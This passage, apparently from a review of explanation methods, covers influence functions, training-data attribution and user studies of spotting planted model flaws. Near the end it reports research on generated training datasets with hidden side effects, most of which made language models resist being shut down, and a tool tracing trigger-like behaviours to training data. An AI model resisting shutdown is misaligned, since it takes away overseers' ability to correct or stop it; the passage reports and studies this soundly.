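The direct way to measure how much a training example matters is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for every example would require retraining the model once per example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided this by using influence functions, a technique from statistics. These estimate how the model's loss on a case (a measure of how wrong the model is about it) would change if one training example were given slightly more weight, rather than deleted.

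For a training example *z* and a test case *z*<sub>test</sub>, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The symbol θ̂ stands for the model's fitted parameters, such as the weights in Ana's score. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which describes how that loss changes as the parameters change, and therefore which way the example pulls them. *H*, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss over all the training examples. Where the curvature is high, the other examples hold the parameters more firmly in place, so multiplying by the inverse of *H* turns the pull into a smaller movement. The gradient for the test case then converts that movement into a change in the test case's loss. The minus sign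 reflects that training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would make the model more wrong about the test case, and a negative influence means the opposite. Deleting one of *n* examples is the same as reducing its weight by 1/*n*, so the estimated effect is −𝓘/*n*.

In an invented example, a lender has records of ten men and ten women, and its model uses only gender to predict how many days late a borrower will repay. The model has two parameters, its prediction for men and its prediction for women. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient of a woman's loss with respect to the women's parameter is the prediction minus her actual delay.

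The best prediction for the women is their average delay, which is four days. Ana goes on to repay one day late, so her loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5 and her gradient is 3. Ines, one of the ten women in the records, repaid 13 days late, while the other nine were at most five days late. Ines's gradient is 4 − 13 = −9. The curvature for the women's prediction is 0.5, because half of the records affect it. Her influence on Ana's loss is therefore

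$$-3 \times \frac{1}{0.5} \times (-9) = 54$$

With 20 records, deleting Ines should change Ana's loss by −54/20 = −2.7. Retraining without Ines lowers the average delay to three days and Ana's loss to 2, a change of −2.5. The estimate is slightly off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a full deletion.

Every record with any influence on Ana's prediction belongs to a woman. A reader who saw only women on the list and knew that half of the borrowers are men would have good reason to suspect that the model uses gender. But Ines is at the top, so the reader might blame one bad record instead.

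### Influential examples and similar examples

A search for similar cases would give a different list. It might well start with a man whose income, loan and payment history match Ana's. His influence is zero because men's records do not affect the prediction for women. A woman who repaid exactly four days late also has no influence, even if the rest of her file is identical to Ana's, because the model already predicts her delay perfectly and her record does not change the parameters.

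Koh and Liang describe the same two differences for logistic regression. Examples that the model fits badly get more influence, which lets outliers dominate, and the Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples resist a change. They trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some training images of a 7 made it less confident about a test image of a 7, because the model treated the two images as very different. A measure based on similarity alone missed these harmful examples. However, the examples ranked highest by influence can look odd to a reader who expects cases like the one in question.

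### Why estimates for deep networks can be unreliable

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can satisfy both assumptions. Koh and Liang compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining a logistic regression model for 500 handwritten digits, and the two matched closely. Deep networks, however, have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them.

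Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, retrained the network leaving out one of them at a time, and compared the estimated order of influence with the actual order. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) for the test image that each network got most wrong. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

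| Network, from shallow to deep | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The estimates are less accurate in deeper networks. Their accuracy also depends on the image. For an image with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was 0.09. Basu and colleagues give several reasons for the errors: retraining can settle in a different minimum, curvature grows with depth and makes the straight-line estimate less accurate, and the inverse of *H* has to be approximated for large networks.

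With ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Poor estimates may not be the only cause. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million, so there may be no stable effect for the formula to estimate. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of examples instead.

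Later work has not settled why the estimates fail. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) calls the reason unclear and re-examines how researchers validate the estimates. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes that influence functions predict an example's effect over only a limited number of training steps.

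Even if the order is inexact, the list can help someone find a flaw, as long as the flaw is more common near the top than in the rest of the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports a test of this with deliberately wrong labels. For a misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had wrong labels. For a misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, in a collection where 20% of the labels were wrong. The paper treats three as meaningfully more than chance, but ten X-rays picked at random would include at least three wrong labels about 32% of the time. The other seven included scans with odd patterns or artefacts, which might distract a reader or be worth investigating.

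### Looking for a flaw that researchers already suspected

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to the language model BERT. They measured influence on the model's prediction rather than on the correct answer. This suits explanation because a loan officer, for example, wants to know what supported a refusal before anyone knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

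They also tested the estimates on groups of training examples. For each test case, they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported the prediction and retrained the model. The model's confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 6.0% for film reviews and 11.6% for sentence pairs. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for film reviews and hardly changed it for sentence pairs. These results are more encouraging than those for single images, but removing a thousand examples at once is a much easier test.

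The sentence pairs came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers already knew that models for this task often take a shortcut and answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. Language researchers usually call a spurious feature like this word overlap an artefact. One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training examples for this pair all had two sentences that shared many words, but none had anything to do with managers. One was the sentence "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. The overlap in these examples suggests that the model had answered correctly for the wrong reason.

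To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve relating each training example's influence to its share of overlapping words. The curve's coefficient is positive when overlap is common among the most influential examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The coefficient averaged about 3.3 thousandths for test pairs from a known diagnostic collection, which were built to have complete overlap, and 0.65 for ordinary sentence pairs. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence of pairs whose answer had been "yes", the coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53 and the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27.

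The coefficient was almost the same when the model answered "yes" (3.28) as when it answered "no" (3.30). So it shows that overlap affected which training examples were influential, but not that overlap decided the answer. Han and colleagues say that finding a spurious feature in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. A sound model might also rely on overlapping training pairs when it judges an overlapping pair. They had no such model to compare with, so we don't know how often their measure would wrongly flag one.

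They also knew what to measure before they started, and they ran no user study. A reader without that knowledge would have to infer word overlap from "Because you're having fun" without help. Later uses often start with similar knowledge. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a search for biased labels among the human preferences that developers use to train chatbots. The method picked out 100 suspicious labels for people to check, but it relied on test cases designed to expose a preference for longer answers.

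### Highlighting words inside the influential examples

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduces training-feature attribution, which finds influential training examples and highlights the words that made them influential. One variant identifies these words by calculating how an example's influence would change with small changes to each word.

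A model might wrongly associate exclamation marks with toxic language. For the harmless message "yo! that's sick", a ranking of influential training examples might then return "shut up!". A reader would naturally assume the insult made it relevant. If the software highlights only the exclamation mark, the problem is much easier to see.

Software can show the highlighted examples as heat maps, or it can list the words it highlights most often. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the list on film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "6/10". The task was to judge the reviewer's opinion from the text, so they treated the rating as an artefact. Replacing each rating with its opposite (10 minus the rating) changed 34% of the predictions, which confirmed that the model used the ratings. They counted the method as successful on a review if the top five words included a number from 1 to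 10.

In the word-overlap test, success meant that the top highlighted word in a training example appeared in both sentences. In the table of main results, "simple" and "integrated" are two ways of scoring words with gradients.

| What the software used | Film reviews | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Feature attribution on the test case, simple | 64.0% | not applicable |
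| Feature attribution on the test case, integrated | 78.0% | not applicable |
| Influential examples, all words weighted equally | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Influential examples, simple highlighting | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Influential examples, integrated highlighting | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| Similar examples, simple highlighting | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Similar examples, integrated highlighting | 53.0% | 80.9% |

Highlighting was decisive for ratings, because without it common words filled the top five. For word overlap, highlighting added only about six to eight percentage points to the influential examples, and the similar examples did far better. The comparison between influential and similar examples is hard to interpret because every test pair had complete overlap, so a search for similar pairs may return overlapping ones whatever the model has learned. There is also no result for similar examples without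 highlighting, which would show how much the retrieval contributed alone.

These success rates are for the software alone. A person would still have to see the number 8 in a list of five words and realise that the model was using ratings. All the test cases also contained the artefact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good set of test cases the biggest caveat to their approach. A list built from reviews without ratings would be unlikely to include a rating.

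They also used the method to look for unreported flaws. In a hate-speech model, they read the influential tweets and found nothing obviously wrong. They then counted the highlighted words, and "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" stood out. Hiding "white" changed a third of the predictions for tweets that contained it, while hiding a random word changed 1.8%. But ordinary feature attribution, a simpler method, also found suspicious words in this model, including "you" and "@".

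Whole examples were more useful for a question-answering model. When a question had the form "Is X the same as Y?", the influential examples tended to have that form too. The researchers noticed this and changed the questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed. Because the flaw was in the sentence structure, a reader could see it by comparing a few short questions.

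### Nine students and three planted flaws

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then asked nine graduate students in natural language processing and machine learning to find planted flaws in models trained on film reviews. The researchers made three versions of the training data. In one, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into each positive review that had a suitable place for it. In another, they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names. In the third, they kept only male pronouns in positive reviews and only female pronouns in negative ones. These words predicted the label in the training reviews but not in the test reviews.

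Each student did three tasks, each with a different flaw and a different type of explanation, paired at random. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, then named the words most likely to be artefacts and the label that went with each. They could also type in their own text and see what the model predicted.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Correct label for the word | Inputs tried | Minutes |
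|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole influential examples | 3.7% | 100.0% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution on the review | 31.6% | 100.0% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlighted words | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With whole examples, the students found almost nothing and, according to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, mostly gave up early. The ranking didn't show why a long review was influential, so the students had to work that out themselves. The planted adjective was only one word in each review, and the researchers drew it at random from six, so two influential reviews would contain the same one only about a sixth of the time. Students who compared two reviews would usually have found some other shared word. Consistent with this, they spent about as long as they did with feature attribution but tested less than a third as many inputs, presumably because they had few candidate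 words to test.

Highlighting gave participants candidate words. The lead over feature attribution is weak evidence of a real difference, because only nine people did each task, once each, and random pairing may have given one method the easier flaws. The gap between 3.7% and either of the other results is much more convincing. Even with the best method, participants missed more than half of the planted words, in models where those words effectively determined the label.

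The students also had advantages that an auditor might lack. They knew that the flaw consisted of particular words, they had experience with similar models, and the model had misclassified all ten reviews. Every model had a planted flaw, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. It also had no group who could try inputs without an explanation, so some of the successes may have come from trying inputs. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which also included a training-point ranking, participants did not know what might be wrong.

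### What developers say they want

Researchers have since asked users what they would like from training-point rankings more often than they have measured what users can find with them. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and human resources. None had heard of training data attribution. People who only used a system generally lacked the interest or time to examine its training data, while developers thought a ranking could help them find faulty data.

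A later survey showed 31 people who had developed models a mistake by a bird classifier and a mistake by a credit-scoring model, and let them adjust the explanation until it seemed most useful. They could choose whether to rank examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight, and had no clear favourite. They preferred a list of ten examples, the maximum, to a shorter one. This agrees with the advice by Basu and colleagues to look at groups, and a pattern is easier to see in ten examples than in one. But the survey recorded people's preferences, not whether they diagnosed the mistakes correctly, and Pezeshkpour's study with students shows that people may get little from examples without highlighting.

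In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) studied descriptions of a whole training dataset instead of rankings. Their 32 participants preferred detailed descriptions, which took more mental effort but improved perceived trust, fairness and understanding. As with the audit statement in the hiring experiment, these ratings do not show whether a reader would notice bad data.

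### Do the top examples for a language model contain the cause?

A reliable ranking of training examples would be especially valuable for language models, which learn from far more text than anyone can read. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. Like Basu and colleagues, they attribute this to approximation errors and uncertain convergence during training. They also fault the definition itself, because influence functions estimate changes in a model's parameters, which do not always correspond to changes in its behaviour.

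Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the rankings against a known cause. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that had a particular property of language, such as the use of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model got a test sentence right, it had presumably learned the property from the removed sentences. They could then count how many of the ten most influential training sentences were among those removed.

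The models were small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design, trained on up to 5.6 billion word pieces. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training examples had the right property. The highest share was 51% for words such as "anymore" that need a negative, and 30% for "himself". For facts, such as that Paris is in France, the highest share was 35% with one collection of text and 26% with another.

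Most of the other grammatical examples were related to the pattern but did not match it exactly. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself" without containing "himself". In one analysis of facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly partly because the method gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

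Such a list may describe quite accurately how the model learned and still be a poor guide for a person looking for a flaw. If three of ten sentences have the relevant property and most of the others are related to it in different ways, a reader could easily settle on the wrong pattern. The researchers also got their best rankings by comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect twin, an advantage an auditor would not have. For "himself" and "anymore", the correct sentence alone was not enough.

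Ranking training examples by influence can help fix a model without helping anyone understand it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained language models on harmful advice and used influence scores to choose which examples to include. Choosing by influence had a larger effect on how often the models misbehaved than choosing by qualities such as how wrong or overconfident the advice was. Those qualities were only moderately correlated with influence, and the researchers could not say what else made an example influential. A developer could delete the most influential examples and get a better model, but would not know which other data had the same problem.

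In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used software to name the pattern as well. They studied odd behaviour. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Their tool, TURF, starts from a strange response, searches the training data and produces a sentence of the form "When the model sees this trigger, it does that". They demonstrated it on Tülu 3, a model with public training data, and tested the causes by removing data. With this tool, a reader checks a claim instead of doing the hardest part of the students' task.

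### Searching the data without a ranking

Ranking training examples by influence starts from a particular prediction, so somebody must already have noticed that prediction or chosen it as a test. People with access to the training data can instead search it for anything suspicious, before or after training. A search depends on a good guess about what to look for, while a ranking depends on an accurate estimate of influence and a reader who can interpret the result. Sindlinger and colleagues compared their rankings with a keyword search. For "himself", all of the keyword search's top ten results had the right property, compared with 30% for the best ranking. The keyword search did worse for facts and for two of the other grammatical properties.

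Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well experts can predict a dataset's side effects by reading the data alone. They used software to generate small training datasets that looked ordinary but changed a language model's behaviour in a way unrelated to their apparent content. One contained everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Machine-learning researchers read the datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each would cause. They first saw ten examples from each dataset and could open all 150.

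The analysis covered 168 guesses by 21 experts. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The chance rate was so high because many datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, the experts were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

A language model that did the same task scored 86%, or 57% when only the intended behaviour counted as correct. Much of the gap came from one answer, resistance to being shut down, which about 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer, without reading the datasets, would have scored about as well as the experts.

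The software had searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so experts would probably do better with ordinary data. The experts also had no model to query and no strange output to explain, while the students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study had both. A fair comparison would give people the same flawed model and let some search its training data while others received a ranking with highlighted words. Neither study did this. Pezeshkpour and colleagues left out methods that use only the data, and Ye and colleagues gave their experts no ranking.

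## Can people find a flaw they were not told to look for?

The students who searched film reviews for planted words knew that the flaw was a word, and Sixt and colleagues gave their participants a list of five attributes to judge. The engineer with the arthritis model has no hint about what kind of flaw to look for. The hope that explanations alone would help someone in her position find it comes in large part from a small experiment with photographs of wolves.

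### Wolves in the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input. To test it, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

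The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the questions again.

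Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. This is a real success because the students had to work out the flaw for themselves, but it was also an easy case. Nearly half of them suspected the background without any explanation, and both of the classifier's errors pointed to it. Everyone saw the photographs without explanations first, so a second look may also have helped. The experiment did not include a sound classifier, so it could not measure false alarms.

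Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted online messages about religion into Christianity and atheism. The first relied partly on message headers and authors' names. It correctly classified 94.0% of test messages from the same source, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. The second, trained after the researchers removed many of these misleading features from the data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse model. Online workers who saw the most important words for both classifiers side by side were good at picking the better one. General suspicion could not have helped them, because they had to choose one of the two. But they knew that one was better, whereas the engineer has only one model to look at.

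In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the wolf experiment with 242 people and a stricter design. Each person saw only one type of heat map, or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new photographs without heat maps. The classifier misclassified about half of the photographs, so people who simply identified the animal would match its predictions about half of the time.

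In the third round, people who had studied without heat maps guessed the classifier's predictions correctly 62.9% of the time. People who had seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, the most successful method, were right 84.1% of the time. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly, raising accuracy to about 78%. This is good evidence that heat maps can teach people how a classifier with an obvious background flaw behaves. However, people have a strong reason to look for a flaw in a classifier that is wrong half of the time, while the arthritis model does well on its test X-rays.

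On a harder problem, none of the same methods helped people predict the output of a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show where to look but not what to look for. For example, a bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier is using the ear's width or its pointed tip. Across their experiments, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

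In each experiment, one group saw heat maps that marked eye-catching regions of the image and were unrelated to the classifier. In the wolf experiment, this group did slightly worse than people without heat maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for that is thin. In a third experiment, with photographs of leaves, people who saw the unrelated maps did slightly better than people without maps in all three rounds.

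### Dogs on planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had experience with machine learning. The classifier recognised ten breeds of dog. To create a flawed version, the researchers gave each breed its own background in the training pictures, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for Chihuahuas.

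Participants saw pictures of four breeds at a time, with the predicted breed and a heat map for each. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason. The pictures for the flawed model also had the planted backgrounds, so the flaw was always visible. The heat maps came from three methods. Gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds it up as the picture goes from black to full brightness.

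| Heat map method | Sound model: median (average) | Flawed model: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models from heat maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. This is a fair summary for the other defects it tested, such as scrambled training labels, which made the model name the wrong breeds, but it fits the background flaw less well. With Gradient and SmoothGrad, participants rated the flawed model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower on average than the sound one. Most participants who rated the flawed model said the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Some still recommended the flawed model, and with Integrated Gradients its average rating was slightly higher than the sound model's.

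Every group saw heat maps, so people may have rated the flawed model lower partly because the pictures looked strange. That can't be the whole explanation, because ratings did not fall when the heat maps came from Integrated Gradients.

The same paper includes a quick test of training-point rankings, without participants. For test pictures with a planted background, 91% of the most influential 1% of training pictures also had one. But the researchers already knew what to look for and chose test pictures that contained it.

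### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations still help when people do not know what the flaw is and may be looking at images that do not contain it. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog pictures into ten breeds.

The researchers planted three spurious features, one per flawed model: a tag with a hospital's initials, "MGH", a stripe made of two vertical lines, and a blur that softened the image's background. Each feature went with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag went with pre-puberty. The researchers call the tag and the stripe visible and the blur non-visible, although a person could see the blur if they knew to look.

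The spurious score measures how strongly a model relies on such a feature. Let *x* be an image without the tag, *x*⁺ the same image with the tag, *f* the model's prediction and *j* the class that goes with the tag:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a model places none of 1,000 untagged X-rays in the pre-puberty group. If pasting the tag onto them moves 900 into that group, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and as sound only if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

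These thresholds make the right answers clear, but they limit the study to extreme flaws. A model that the tag swayed in half of the cases would count as neither flawed nor sound. The recidivism model that Dodge and colleagues trained on biased data would almost certainly count as sound, because changing a defendant's race rarely flipped its predictions.

### Known flaws, unknown flaws and false alarms

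Before involving any participants, the researchers compared heat maps by computer using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

They defined three main measures. The known-flaw measure compares a flawed model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The cause-for-concern measure, used for unknown flaws, compares the flawed and sound models' maps of the same *untagged* image. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of the same tagged image. A variant compares the sound model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map for the flawed model.

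The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. The ranges cover Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. A fourth method, Guided Backprop, behaved differently.

| Measure | Better if | Tag | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | High | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
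| False alarm | Low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Low | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

The first row shows a clear difference between visible and non-visible flaws. If people know about the tag and inspect a tagged X-ray, the heat map will highlight roughly the right place, but it does not do so for the blur. Even a perfect map would be hard to interpret, because it would highlight the whole background without showing that blur was the reason. Colin and colleagues describe this gap between "where" and "what".

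The second row represents an engineer who sees only untagged X-rays. The flawed model has learned that a tag means pre-puberty. When there is no tag, it predicts from the bones, much as a sound model does. The heat map scores the pixels in the image, so it can't highlight a tag that isn't there. At most, it might highlight the empty corner where the tag would have been.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps do not reveal the tag to someone who does not know about it. Their reasoning is sound, but the similarity scores support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. By the paper's rule of thumb, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps are only weakly similar, so the maps did differ. Only Guided Backprop produced highly similar maps. The scores for the blur are even lower, so if a lower score really meant a more revealing map, the blur would be easier to notice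 than the tag.

Two heat maps can differ without either one looking suspicious, and the engineer has only one model, so there are no other maps to compare. Two sound models that started training from different random numbers might also produce weakly similar maps. Comparing such pairs would show whether a similarity of 0.37 is unusual.

How often the situation in the second row arises depends on where the engineer gets her test images. If the X-rays come from the original hospital, every young child's hand will have a tag, whereas she would see only untagged X-rays if they came from a different hospital.

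The false-alarm results are more worrying. A sound model's maps should not highlight the tag, but they were moderately similar to an ideal map of it. For the hand X-rays, the flawed model's maps were closer to that ideal, by 0.09 to 0.21 depending on the method. For the dog breeds, the difference almost disappeared, and with Gradient the sound model's maps were slightly closer than the flawed model's (0.76 against 0.71). A person who saw the tag highlighted in a picture of a dog would therefore have little reason to conclude that the model relied on it.

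### Concepts and influential examples

For concept-based explanations, Adebayo and colleagues used a method called TCAV. Someone collects images that contain a concept, in this study 325 for each one. The software trains a simple classifier to separate these images from others, using the activity inside the network. This gives a direction that stands for the concept. The software then checks how much the score for a class changes when the activity moves in that direction:

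$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla_{h} f_k(x) \cdot v_C$$

Here *h* is the activity in one layer, *f*<sub>*k*</sub> is the score for class *k*, and *v*<sub>*C*</sub> is the direction for concept *C*. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and finger joints, plus the planted features.

This method detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. When they compared only the scores for parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound models. An engineer who tests only the wrist and finger joints therefore gets no sign that the model uses the tag. Software that finds concepts by cutting images into segments might have removed the need to guess what to test for, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and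 did not work for the stripe or the blur.

Training-point rankings have a similar limitation. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a ranking can expose a model's reliance on a tag only if the inspected X-ray has the tag and the reader notices that the most influential training X-rays have it too. Tagged training X-rays mainly affect the parameters that respond to the tag, so they have little influence on the prediction for an untagged X-ray.

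An exception occurs when the engineer inspects an untagged hand and the list contains any pre-puberty hands. She will then see tags, because every pre-puberty hand in the flawed model's training data had one. But she may reasonably take them for a harmless feature of that hospital's X-rays.

The ranking can also make a flawed model look better. One way to judge a list is by the share of top examples in the same class as the inspected case, and this share rose when the model relied on a planted feature. A reader who saw a young child's X-ray with a list of only other young children's X-rays might be reassured, even though the X-rays were connected because of the tag.

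### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and randomly assigned them to two groups. They told one group about possible spurious features but did not tell the other (the blinded participants). Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions with SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores, influential training examples or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment.

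The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk means that the average differed significantly from the average without an explanation in the same column.

| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept-based | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

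According to the paper, no explanation was effective for participants who weren't told about the flaw, and among those who were told, only concept scores led people to reject the model. This is true if "effective" means a median rating of 1 or 2. A rating of 3 is neutral, so a company that releases any model its testers don't reject would have released this one.

But rejection is a demanding test, and it leaves out the ratings of the sound model. Without explanations, blinded participants gave both models a median rating of 4. With heat maps or concept scores, the sound model's median was still 4 and the flawed model's was 3. A useful explanation should lower only the flawed model's rating in this way, although the drop was small. Every type of explanation also significantly changed the average rating that blinded participants gave the flawed model (see the asterisks in the second column).

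Influential examples did worse. Blinded participants who saw them gave both models a 3. The examples seem to have made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart, much like the invented explanation A in the signal-detection example. This result fits the experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which students who read whole influential examples found almost none of the planted words.

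Comparison with the sound model also qualifies the success of concept scores among people told about possible flaws. These participants gave the flawed model a median rating of 2 and the sound one a 3. Blinded participants gave them 3 and 4, so telling people seems to have lowered both ratings by a point without widening the gap. With heat maps, the medians were 4 and 3 in both groups. Judging by the medians alone, the type of explanation affected how well people separated the two models, while being told about possible flaws mainly made some participants stricter.

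None of these gaps is reliable, because a median on a five-point scale is a crude measure. If eleven people give a 4 and ten give a 3, the median is 4. If one person then switches from 4 to 3, the median drops to 3, although the average falls by less than 0.05. A median can also hide a sharp split. It is 3 if five people firmly reject the model with a 1, one gives a 3 and five give a 5. The told group without explanations rated the flawed model a point *higher* than the sound one, so a one-point gap can evidently appear without explanations.

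The asterisks mark comparisons between each explanation and no explanation for one model at a time, so they do not show whether an explanation widened the gap in ratings between the sound and the flawed model, which is the important question. Answering it requires testing whether that gap differs with and without the explanation. In the first column, heat maps and no explanation both have a median of 4, yet their averages differ significantly, and the medians do not show which average was higher. The share of people who gave each model a 1 or a 2 would also help, because it would directly give the rates of hits and false alarms.

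The flawed model did better with SmoothGrad in 2022 than in 2020, when its median was 2. In 2020 the flaw filled the background of every picture, and more of the participants knew machine learning. They did not know about the planted backgrounds either, so the chance of finding an unknown flaw probably depends a good deal on how much of the picture the flaw takes up.

### Differences that people cannot see

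*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), the most direct reply to the 2022 study, criticises its three measures. The values for heat maps, concepts and influential examples are in different units, so they can't be used to compare the types of explanation. The measures can also give a method that reveals nothing about the model almost the same score as a perfect one. In a test on invented heat maps, ideal maps scored 0.99 to 1.00 on all three measures, and maps of pure random noise scored 0.97 to 1.00.

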